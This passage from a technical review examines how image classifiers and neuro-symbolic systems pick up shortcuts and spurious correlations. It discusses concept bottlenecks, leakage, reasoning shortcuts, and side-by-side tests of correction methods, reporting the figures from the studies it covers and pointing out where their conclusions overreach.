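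A bottleneck also lets a person correct the model's concept scores while using it. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the bone spur score, and f then recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted scores with the recorded true values. Correcting two of the ten signs lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was the most accurate once all ten were correct, since its f had learned from true concept scores. Using concepts only as extra prediction targets doesn't allow such corrections, because the label prediction doesn't depend on the concept predictions.

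### TravelingBirds

Koh and colleagues made a dataset called TravelingBirds to test whether a bottleneck reduces reliance on a shortcut. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. They gave each species its own randomly chosen type of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. For example, all robins might appear against the sky in training and on grassy plains in the test. This is a harsher shift than in Waterbirds, which has only two classes and two types of background.

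| Model | Species misclassified | Concepts misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 62.7% | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 48.2% | 7.2% |

Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to species sharing concepts. Black wings occur in many species and therefore against many backgrounds, so any one background correlates less strongly with black wings than with a species.

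The networks could still use the background as a shortcut. Each species had one kind of background and one set of attributes, so in the training data the background determined every attribute. A network could predict black wings by memorising which places go with black-winged species. Learning to recognise black wings is presumably easier, but the results suggest that the networks did some of both. Concept errors rose from about 3 per cent on the original photographs to about 7 per cent here, or from four wrong attributes per bird to roughly eight, which caused almost half the birds to be misclassified.

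The choice of concepts matters too. If the list had included "lives near water", a network could have learned that concept from the scenery and passed the shortcut through the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

### Leakage

A concept score can carry more information than the concept's name suggests. Suppose a network gives "bone spur" a score of 0.95 when the arthritis is severe and 0.85 when it is mild. Both scores mean that there is a spur, so the concept accuracy is perfect, but the final layer can infer the severity from the difference. Researchers call this leakage. It lets a model use evidence that the expert didn't list, including shortcuts, and it can make corrections harmful. A radiologist who confirmed the spur by setting the score to 1 would push the prediction towards severe disease. Koh and colleagues trained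 a joint model on the X-rays with a λ of only 0.01, and replacing its scores with the true concepts slightly increased the error, possibly for a similar reason.

Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, demonstrated leakage by deleting concepts. Their models need no concept labels because they take their scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase. A linear layer usually combines the scores. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such a layer used the scores for "ratline" (part of a ship's rigging), "horse's foot" and "feline" as evidence for a frog. The researchers picked out 13 clearly irrelevant concepts across the ten classes and set their contributions to zero. Accuracy fell from 96.4 to 85.1 per cent, so these scores had carried information about the classes that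 the concept names don't describe. The fall may overstate the amount of that information, because the researchers didn't let the rest of the model readjust.

Bénard and colleagues replaced the linear layer with boosted trees and rewrote the trees as a sum of curves, one for each concept. In theory, the Hoeffding decomposition guarantees a flat curve for any concept that adds nothing to the others. The method also makes most curves monotone, since a higher score for "beak" should never make "bird" a less likely prediction. On CIFAR-10, the Hoeffding model selected five irrelevant concepts, and deleting them lowered accuracy only from 96.2 to 95.1 per cent.

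In a more controlled test, the researchers added fake concepts made from noisy copies of real scores. When they allowed an average of five concepts per class, fakes made up 42 to 78 per cent of the concepts the linear models selected on six datasets, compared with 0 to 24 per cent for the Hoeffding models. The test covers leakage from one concept into another, but Bénard and colleagues acknowledge that information about the label can still leak into the score of a relevant concept.

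### Retraining on bird concepts or deleting the background

The same study tested whether an expert can repair a bottleneck by choosing among its concepts. The researchers trained a Hoeffding model on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appeared on its matching background. From 533 available concepts, the model selected some that describe birds, such as "gull-like body" and "hooked seabird beak", and some that the researchers classed as background, such as "harbor", "lake" and "tree". The researchers either deleted the background concepts from the trained model or retrained it with only the bird concepts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

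| Hoeffding model | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.6 | 58.0 | 89.3 | 34.9 | 70.4 |
| Background concepts deleted afterwards | 100.0 | 97.7 | 36.1 | 11.7 | 61.4 |
| Retrained on bird concepts only | 98.9 | 68.1 | 82.7 | 41.3 | 72.7 |
| Retrained on background concepts only | 99.1 | 47.6 | 90.0 | 23.2 | 65.0 |

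Deleting the background curves made the model worse. It classified nearly everything as a landbird, because training had balanced the bird curves against the background curves. Retraining restored the balance and raised accuracy in both groups missing from the training data.

Bénard and colleagues' conclusion that bird concepts are sufficient for robust classification is stronger than their results support. After retraining, worst-group accuracy was 41.3 per cent, which is below chance for two classes. The model recognised waterbirds half as often on land as on water, although it used only concepts that describe birds. The most likely explanation is that CLIP's scores for those concepts also depend on the scenery, so that a picture matches "gull-like body" better when it shows the sea. An expert who reads only the list of concepts would not notice this dependence.

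Deleting concepts also helped little on MetaShift, a set of photographs. In one of its shifts, beds appear mostly with cats in training and with dogs in the test. Deleting "cat" cut the linear model's accuracy on beds from 78 per cent to zero and the Hoeffding model's from 87 to 82 per cent. Across six such shifts and both kinds of model, deletion raised overall accuracy only once, by 0.4 percentage points.

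### Logical rules as layers and losses

In a concept bottleneck, f usually learns from data how concepts determine the label, but sometimes an expert can state this relationship as a rule. Systems that combine neural networks with such rules are called neuro-symbolic. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a self-driving car that must stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian ahead. A network estimates the probability of each concept from the camera image, and the rule turns these probabilities into a decision.

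One approach puts the rule into a final layer. The layer considers every combination of concepts and adds up the probabilities of those that imply each action:

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), summed over the combinations c for which the rule gives y.

Suppose the network predicts a red light with probability 0.9 and a pedestrian with probability 0.2, independently of each other. The car may go only if neither is present, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of stopping is 0.92. If the correct action is to stop, the training loss is −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. If the correct action is to go, the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5.

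The other approach, called the semantic loss, uses the same sum as a penalty. The network predicts the concepts and the action directly, and training minimises the ordinary loss plus μ × (−ln P), where P is the probability that the concepts agree with the correct action under the rule. This is a soft constraint, because the trained network can still predict an action that contradicts its own concepts, especially on unfamiliar images. The layer is a hard constraint and gives any action that breaks the rule a probability of zero.

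Both versions can require a lot of computation, since 21 yes-or-no concepts have more than two million combinations. Software can often compress the sum by exploiting regularities in the rules. Logic Tensor Networks avoid the sum by using fuzzy logic, in which statements have degrees of truth. They compute "a or b" as a + b − ab, which also gives 0.92 here. But this formula can give a statement that is always true a score below 1. If "red light" has a value of 0.9, then "red light or no red light" scores 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

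A correct decision also gives little evidence of which concept was right. In the example, raising the probability of a red light by 0.01 raises the probability of stopping by 0.008, while the same increase for a pedestrian adds only 0.001. Training on "stop" therefore mostly raises the probability of whichever concept is already more likely. If the image shows a pedestrian and no red light, each training step makes the network assign a higher probability to a red light that isn't there.

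### How a model can obey the rule and misread the concepts

A neuro-symbolic system can obey its stated rules and predict the right labels while its concepts mean something unintended. This is called a reasoning shortcut. It can happen when developers train the system with labels for the final answer only, which they often do because labelling concepts is expensive and the rules seem to fix what the concepts mean.

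A simple example is the rule y = a XOR b, where y is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. Suppose a network reads a and b from two images but swaps 0 and 1 in both. Swapping both never changes whether they differ, so every prediction of y is correct even though every reading of a and b is wrong. If a developer then reuses the same concepts to compute a AND b, the result is wrong whenever a and b are equal, because the network reads two 0s as two 1s and two 1s as two 0s.

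| True a, b | Concepts the network predicts | True XOR | Predicted XOR | True AND | Predicted AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The AND predictions are wrong in half the cases, including the only one where the answer should be 1.

This is a form of underspecification that more data can't fix. The table already contains every possible example, without noise or spurious correlations, and the rule is correct. If a developer needs only accurate XOR predictions, the swap does no harm. It matters when people read the concepts as an explanation or use them under a different rule. A car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop for both. But if an ambulance uses the same concepts and may pass red lights in an emergency, it will drive at pedestrians it mistakes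 for red lights.

### Four causes and their remedies

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count these solutions. If m combinations of concepts lead to the same label, a sufficiently flexible network can map each one to any of the m without changing its predictions. That gives mᵐ possibilities for each label, and multiplying across labels gives the total. Two-bit XOR has two combinations for each label, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 solutions, only one of them intended. With three bits and a label for whether the number of ones is odd, there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536.

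The count depends on the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective, and the structure of the network. Each factor suggests a remedy: developers can add rules or tasks, label some of the concepts, require the network to reconstruct its input from the concepts, or have it predict each concept separately. Reconstruction helps because the network can no longer assign the same concept values to two different combinations. The table applies the researchers' formulas to the three-bit task.

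| Remedy | Solutions left | Combinations with concept labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65,536 | None |
| Reconstruction | 576 | None |
| Concept labels for three combinations per class | 16 | 6 of 8 |
| Reconstruction and the same concept labels | 1 | 6 of 8 |
| The same small network reads each bit | 1 | None |

Reading each bit with the same network is the easiest remedy, and it worked in practice. Marconato and colleagues trained 30 near-optimal models for each of three methods: DeepProbLog (which uses a rule layer), the semantic loss, and Logic Tensor Networks. On the three-bit task, every model learned a reasoning shortcut. On the task of adding two handwritten digits, between 83 and 100 per cent did, even though the training data contained all 100 pairs of digits. When the same network read each bit or digit separately, no model learned a shortcut on either task.

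The remedy depends on the rule, however. In two-bit XOR, a network shared by both bits can still swap 0 and 1, because flipping both bits leaves the label unchanged. With three bits, the same swap would change the label. In the two-bit case, a concept label for a single image of a 0 would rule out the swap.

#### When the data omit combinations

The researchers then trained on only 16 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Separate reading no longer suffices. The even pairs require

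0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12.

In these equations, the network's reading of 4 determines its readings of the other even digits, and any reading of 4 from 4 to 9 works. The odd digits also have six consistent sets of readings, which makes 36 combinations. (Marconato and colleagues give seven sets each for the even and odd digits, but the equations allow only six.) One solution reads 0 and 6 as 3, 2 and 8 as 5, and 4 as 7. A similar solution for the odd digits also uses only 3, 5 and 7. With these two solutions, the network gets every sum right even though it misreads every digit.

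In principle, concept labels for 4 and 9 rule out every solution but the correct one. The table shows how well the trained networks predicted the concepts, measured by the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 100 for perfect predictions. The entropy term rewards a network for using all ten digits equally often.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
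|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Concept labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels and entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Concept labels, entropy term and reconstruction | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedy, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks still scored 99.3 and 98.1 on the sums. Labelling two digits had little effect alone but a large effect when combined with the entropy term, at least for two of the methods. The combination may work because, if every digit must have a different reading, only two of the 36 solutions remain: the intended one and one that exchanges even and odd digits. One labelled digit is then enough to choose between them. The semantic loss probably did worse because, in this version, a separate network turned the concepts into sums and could compensate for misread digits.

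The tuning may also have made the remedies less effective. The researchers first chose settings by how well the models predicted sums on validation data, and a reasoning shortcut doesn't affect those predictions.

A second task can remove the need for concept labels. In another experiment, the only training pairs were 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Networks that learned only to add them had a concept F1 of about zero with every method. One wrong solution maps the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 0, 1 and 4, which gives the right sums but makes the product of 1 and 3 equal to 0. When the networks also had to predict the products, concept F1 rose to between 98.3 and 99.8. Both targets here depend on the same concepts through known rules, whereas an ordinary extra target only influences the shared representation. The developer has to find a suitable second task and label it.

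#### Driving scenes

On real driving scenes, Marconato and colleagues found no easy remedy. The BDD-OIA dataset has about 16,000 training images with 21 concepts each, and the system must choose among moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. By their formula, about 10⁹⁰³ readings of the concepts would fit both the rules and a complete set of labels.

| Training of DeepProbLog | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
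|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With concept labels and entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |

The larger improvement required labels for all 21 concepts in every training image, or about 336,000 annotations, and the score for predicting actions fell by about three points. A developer who compared the models by their action scores would therefore have chosen one that predicted the concepts less well. Even with full labels, predictions of the concepts for turning left remained poor, because annotators had marked many of these concepts as absent when they were needed to explain the turn.

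### Which rules leave only one reading?

Ideally, an expert would know before training whether a set of rules permits reasoning shortcuts. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) list the kinds of image and the possible concepts, then ask how many one-to-one matchings between them satisfy every rule. The rules exclude shortcuts if the intended matching is the only one that does.

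They prove that such rules must be discriminative, meaning that exchanging any two concepts in a valid matching always breaks a rule. XOR fails this test because exchanging 0 and 1 breaks nothing. A task with the digits 0 to 3 can fail it too. If the rules require the readings of 0 and 3 to add up to 3, and the readings of 1 and 2 to do the same, eight matchings satisfy them.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee a single matching, however. Suppose three concepts are arranged in a circle, and the only rules are that 1 comes right after 0 and 2 right after 1. Exchanging any two concepts breaks a rule, but moving all three one place around the circle doesn't, so three matchings remain. These rules also link all the concepts, so linking them isn't sufficient either. Takemura and colleagues leave open what general property would guarantee a single matching.

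For a particular set of rules, a developer can use a logic solver to search for alternative matchings. If the solver finds one, the developer can fix the meaning of a concept on which that matching differs from the intended one, then search again. Each round removes at least one wrong matching. The search can be slow for large problems because confirming that no alternative exists is coNP-complete, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case.

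The same analysis gives limits on how many concept labels are needed. If k wrong matchings remain and there are r concepts, identifying the right one takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up. It never takes more labels than there are image types on which the matchings disagree. In the task with eight matchings and four concepts, the lower limit is two labels, and two are enough. Learning that 0 means 0 leaves two matchings, and then learning that 1 means 1 leaves only the correct one.

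These limits count labels for whole types of image, on the assumption that a network which learns the meaning of one 4 will read every 4 the same way. In the experiment with even and odd digits, labelling every digit that logically needed it was not enough for training to reach the right solution. The limits are therefore more useful for checking whether the expert has supplied enough information than for estimating the annotation budget.

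A rule can also fail because its condition is never met. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, describe a digit classifier that has no labelled examples of 6. Instead, it has the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never predicting 9 for a rotated image, and so learn nothing about what a 6 looks like.

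Their remedy ties each output of the network to one logical statement, so that when a rule is broken, training directly corrects the prediction responsible. They report that this significantly reduces both vacuous solutions and misread digits. In one of their tests, though, the written rules supply much of the answer. The training data contain only four sums, each from a single pair of digits, and the sums alone allow three readings of the digits. The rule for a sum of 5 requires the first image to be a 2 and the second a 3. This gives the network the same information as a concept label for each image, so the test can't show that the method would find the right digits from the sums alone.

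## Which methods reduce reliance on spurious correlations most when tested side by side?

Researchers have mostly tested the techniques described so far on different datasets, with different networks and amounts of tuning, so the published scores don't show which technique works best. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, applied five correction methods to the same trained image classifiers. They used few images and a very strong spurious correlation, conditions that a hospital might face.

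### Five datasets with few counterexamples

| Dataset | Question for the classifier | Nuisance factor |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | The person's gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
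| Follicles | Has this ovarian follicle started to grow? | Size of the follicle |

For every dataset except Follicles, Delzer and Bender built two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, 98 per cent of the images in each class have that class's usual nuisance value. For example, 98 per cent of dark squares have a bright background, and the same share of bright squares have a dark one. In the asymmetric version, one class has this 98 to 2 split and the other is evenly divided. With 800 images for training and 200 for validation, each minority group has eight training and two validation images. Follicles has 1,507 images and a naturally occurring correlation, and its smallest group has 117 images.

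The starting classifiers were small standard networks trained from random weights. On symmetric Squares, the classifier scored 97.5 per cent on validation data. On test data, its average-group accuracy (the mean across the four groups) was 51.1 per cent, and its worst-group accuracy was 1.8 per cent.

### Correcting a direction inside the network

Like mean projection, two of the methods use the direction between the average representations with and without the nuisance factor, but they compute it from images of a single class. Cancer and hospital are correlated in the full data, so a direction computed from all the images would reflect both.

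P-ClArC projects this direction out. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the average representation of images without the factor, each representation a becomes

a′ = a − v(v · a) + v(v · z).

Suppose a is (2, 5), the colour cast lies along (0, 1), and the second coordinate of z is 1. The corrected representation is (2, 1), and every image corrected this way appears to have the same typical colour.

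RR-ClArC leaves the representation as it is and adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss + λ × (slope of the output along v)².

This method applies the input-gradient penalty to a direction inside the network instead of to marked pixels. Both methods depend on an accurate v, which here is estimated from a comparison with as few as eight images on one side.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

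Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, proposed a method that creates the missing examples. An image generator makes a small, realistic change to a training image that reverses the classifier's decision. To change the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling", for instance, the generator might curve the mouth or darken the watermark. A teacher, normally a human expert, then judges whether the person in the new image is smiling. If only the watermark has changed, the method adds the new image to the training data with its old label, "not smiling", which supplies an unsmiling face with a dark watermark, the combination that the original data lack.

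*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) later described the method as also training on images whose class really has changed, with their new labels. Delzer and Bender discarded these images because most would have enlarged groups that were already common.

The method needs no group labels and can work even when a minority group has no examples, but it needs many judgements. Delzer and Bender generated four images for each original, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. They used a network trained on data with equal groups as the teacher instead of a person.

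### Results with true group labels

The other two methods were last-layer retraining and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Each cell gives average-group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent. The last row averages the nine results above it.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
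| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
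| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
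| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Average | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

Counterfactual distillation had the highest average-group accuracy on six of the nine datasets and the highest worst-group accuracy on four. RR-ClArC had the highest worst-group accuracy on three.

The extra images are the most likely reason for counterfactual distillation's success. Last-layer retraining used only 32 images on every dataset except Follicles, and in most cases the classifier already labelled all of them correctly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. Delzer and Bender also suggest that the last layer may come too late in the network to separate simple features such as brightness. Their results count against this explanation, because counterfactual distillation also retrained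 only the last layer and reached 94.5 per cent on symmetric Squares.

The method failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where average-group accuracy didn't change and worst-group accuracy fell by six points. Delzer and Bender inspected the generated images but couldn't find the fault, partly because judging altered tissue requires a specialist. On the symmetric versions of Smiling, Blond and Camelyon17, worst-group accuracy was still about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

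The ranking is also open to doubt, partly because the test was not independent. Bender is the first author of the paper that introduced counterfactual distillation, and Delzer is a co-author of the 2025 paper on it. The teacher was trained on balanced data that no other method received, although the other methods did receive group labels. Developers normally give last-layer retraining fresh data and use group DRO from the start of training, but Delzer and Bender used both to repair a finished model with data already used to train it. They also trained only one starting classifier per dataset, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. However, the results may understate counterfactual distillation, because they tuned it less than P-ClArC and RR-ClArC to limit the computation needed to generate images.

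### Inferring the groups from saliency maps

Developers often have no labels for the nuisance factor. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) is designed to infer them from the classifier's behaviour. It computes a saliency map for every image and clusters the images by how similar their maps are. Ideally, images that the classifier labelled using the watermark fall into one cluster and those it labelled using the mouth fall into another.

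On Squares the inferred labels were almost perfect. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to the group of unsmiling faces with a dark watermark, but only six belonged there. Delzer and Bender got no usable labels for either version of Blond, for asymmetric Smiling or for symmetric Camelyon17. Some clusters reflected other properties of the images, such as a black bar across a few tissue samples or the background colour behind a face. Automatic clustering rarely worked, so the researchers outlined clusters by hand on a plot. This would have been easier for them than for most developers because they knew which factor they were looking for.

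The table gives average-group and worst-group accuracy with the inferred labels. Counterfactual distillation doesn't use group labels, so its results are the same as before.

| Dataset | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 |
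| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 |
| Follicles | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

Most scores fell, as expected with less accurate labels. RR-ClArC lost 11 points of average-group accuracy on Follicles and finished below the uncorrected classifier. But it gained seven points on symmetric Squares, where the inferred labels were nearly identical to the true ones. Better labels can't explain that gain, which probably reflects how the researchers chose the final model.

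### Choosing a model when validation data share the shortcut

Each method has settings, such as the penalty strength λ or the layer to correct, and developers normally choose them by validation accuracy. Suppose one model for symmetric Squares uses only the background, while another uses the square and is right 95 per cent of the time in every group. On validation data with the same 98 to 2 split, the background model scores 98 per cent and the square model scores 95, so developers would pick the background model. That is the wrong choice, because with equal groups the background model would score 50 per cent and the square model would still score 95.

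Teney and colleagues argue that this problem is general because, without further assumptions, accuracy on data from the training distribution can't reliably identify the model that will do best on shifted data. They trained many classifiers on one network's features, using a version of Camelyon17 in which the training and test images came from different hospitals. Accuracy on images from the training hospitals didn't correlate with accuracy at new hospitals, and the best model for one set of new hospitals was usually not the best for another. They accept that ordinary validation may still be a useful rule of thumb, since real data share some structure.

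In one experiment, a small labelled sample from the new setting was enough to predict accuracy there. Accuracy on 1 per cent of the test images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the whole test set.

Group labels also help in principle, because a model that uses only the background can't achieve a high average-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender used this measure to choose models for every method except counterfactual distillation. But with two validation images in a minority group, the measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for a model's true accuracy in that group runs from 16 to 100 per cent if it gets both images right, and from 1 to 99 per cent if it gets one right. One minority image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points, more than most of the differences between methods.

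Trying many settings makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 settings all produce models that are right on only 20 per cent of minority images. Each model has a 4 per cent chance of classifying both validation images correctly. If the models' errors were independent, there would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one model did so and looked like a success. To measure a group's accuracy to within about 10 points, a developer needs roughly 96 images from it. When the group makes up 1 per cent of the data, a random validation set would need about 9,600 images.

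Delzer and Bender found that validation scores did not always identify the settings that did best on the test set. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, validation scores were highest when the first layer was corrected, but test scores were highest at the sixth. On Follicles, a different way of computing the direction would have raised P-ClArC's test result from 76.6 to 81.1 per cent, but it did not have the best validation score. RR-ClArC, which has the most settings, was the most erratic, while Group DRO, which has few, was more consistent.

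For counterfactual distillation, the researchers used feedback accuracy, the share of generated images for which the teacher agreed that the class had changed. This measure avoids the problem of having too few minority images, but it is only as reliable as the teacher and the generator.

### Benchmarks in which ordinary training kept up

Larger comparisons have often found smaller differences between methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced the DomainBed benchmark in 2021 and found that ordinary training can be surprisingly robust with enough tuning, according to *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024). Yang and colleagues compared 22 methods on several datasets in 2023. Delzer and Bender cite both studies among benchmarks with mixed results, in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the specialised methods.

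Methods rank differently across benchmarks partly because the benchmarks measure different things. When Bell and colleagues reanalysed the 2023 results, they found that the best method on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining, was the second worst on another image benchmark, NICO++. They measured how much of each dataset's difficulty comes from a spurious correlation by comparing an ordinary model with one trained to give small groups more weight. The measure is positive when the reweighted model explains the worst group's labels better than the ordinary model does. It was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so methods that remove a spurious correlation have little to correct on NICO++. At the other extreme, Delzer and Bender constructed most of their datasets to make ordinary training fail.

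Bell and colleagues suggest computing this measure for a new dataset and using whichever method did best on the most similar benchmark. In their test, this gave the best or joint best result on five of eight datasets. Computing the measure requires group labels, so developers who have none can't use this approach.

### Large pretrained models

Delzer and Bender's classifiers started from random weights, but developers now often start from a model trained on hundreds of millions of images. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a version of CLIP on DomainBed's datasets, each time holding back one domain, such as sketches, for testing. They also grouped the test images by how well CLIP had matched them to their correct labels before fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

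| Training | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images | Original test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP as it was) | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL, which aligns features across domains | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| CLIPood, which stays close to the original CLIP | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP worse, and using domain labels to align the features didn't help. The successful methods mostly preserved what CLIP had already learned. All of them remained far below the result in the last row on poorly matched images.

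Studies from 2025 differ on how much specialised methods help. In *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025), the proposed method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4.7 points on the same five datasets. But its ordinary fine-tuning baseline scored 74.3 per cent, nearly nine points more than in Teterwak and colleagues' experiment, although the two versions of CLIP were about equally accurate before fine-tuning. The quality of the baseline can therefore matter more than the choice of method. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that a method that trains CLIP to hide which domain an image comes from did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. On extreme shifts, every method that fine-tuned the whole model did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning.

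Some benchmarks are also now too easy to show differences between the methods. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way on the largest CLIP model's features averaged 98.6 per cent accuracy on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. With the largest models, the specialised method had little or no advantage.

These benchmarks mostly change the style of the images. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) tested spurious backgrounds directly, training on Waterbirds both with and without birds on the wrong background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The first four methods fine-tuned a moderately sized pretrained network, while CLIP and Qwen3-VL (a model that answers questions about images) were not trained on the task.

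| Method | All four groups in training | Only the two majority groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| Earlier augmentation method, using exact bird outlines | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| CLIP | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, told to ignore the background | 70.6 | 70.6 |

Without minority images, last-layer retraining and group DRO did worse than ordinary training because they had no counterexamples to give more weight to. Roder and Schweighofer's method reached 92.2 per cent in that setting. People roughly marked the bird in 287 images, a small network learned to find it in the rest, and the program pasted the birds onto other backgrounds. Like counterfactual distillation, this creates the missing combinations, and in both cases the researchers were testing their own method.

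CLIP's low score shows that large-scale pretraining doesn't by itself remove reliance on backgrounds. Its performance also depends heavily on the subject of the images. On the hardest version of a task with four dog breeds, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 79.9 per cent without further training, compared with 66.7 per cent for the best specialised method and 51.3 per cent for ordinary training. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this partly to the many dog pictures in CLIP's pretraining data.

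## What happens when the expert's knowledge is wrong or incomplete?

In most tests so far, researchers had planted the shortcut themselves or already knew about it, so they could describe it exactly. An expert with unfamiliar data may overlook a shortcut, make a false or imprecise statement, or correctly call a feature unreliable but forget that it also carries good evidence.

### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

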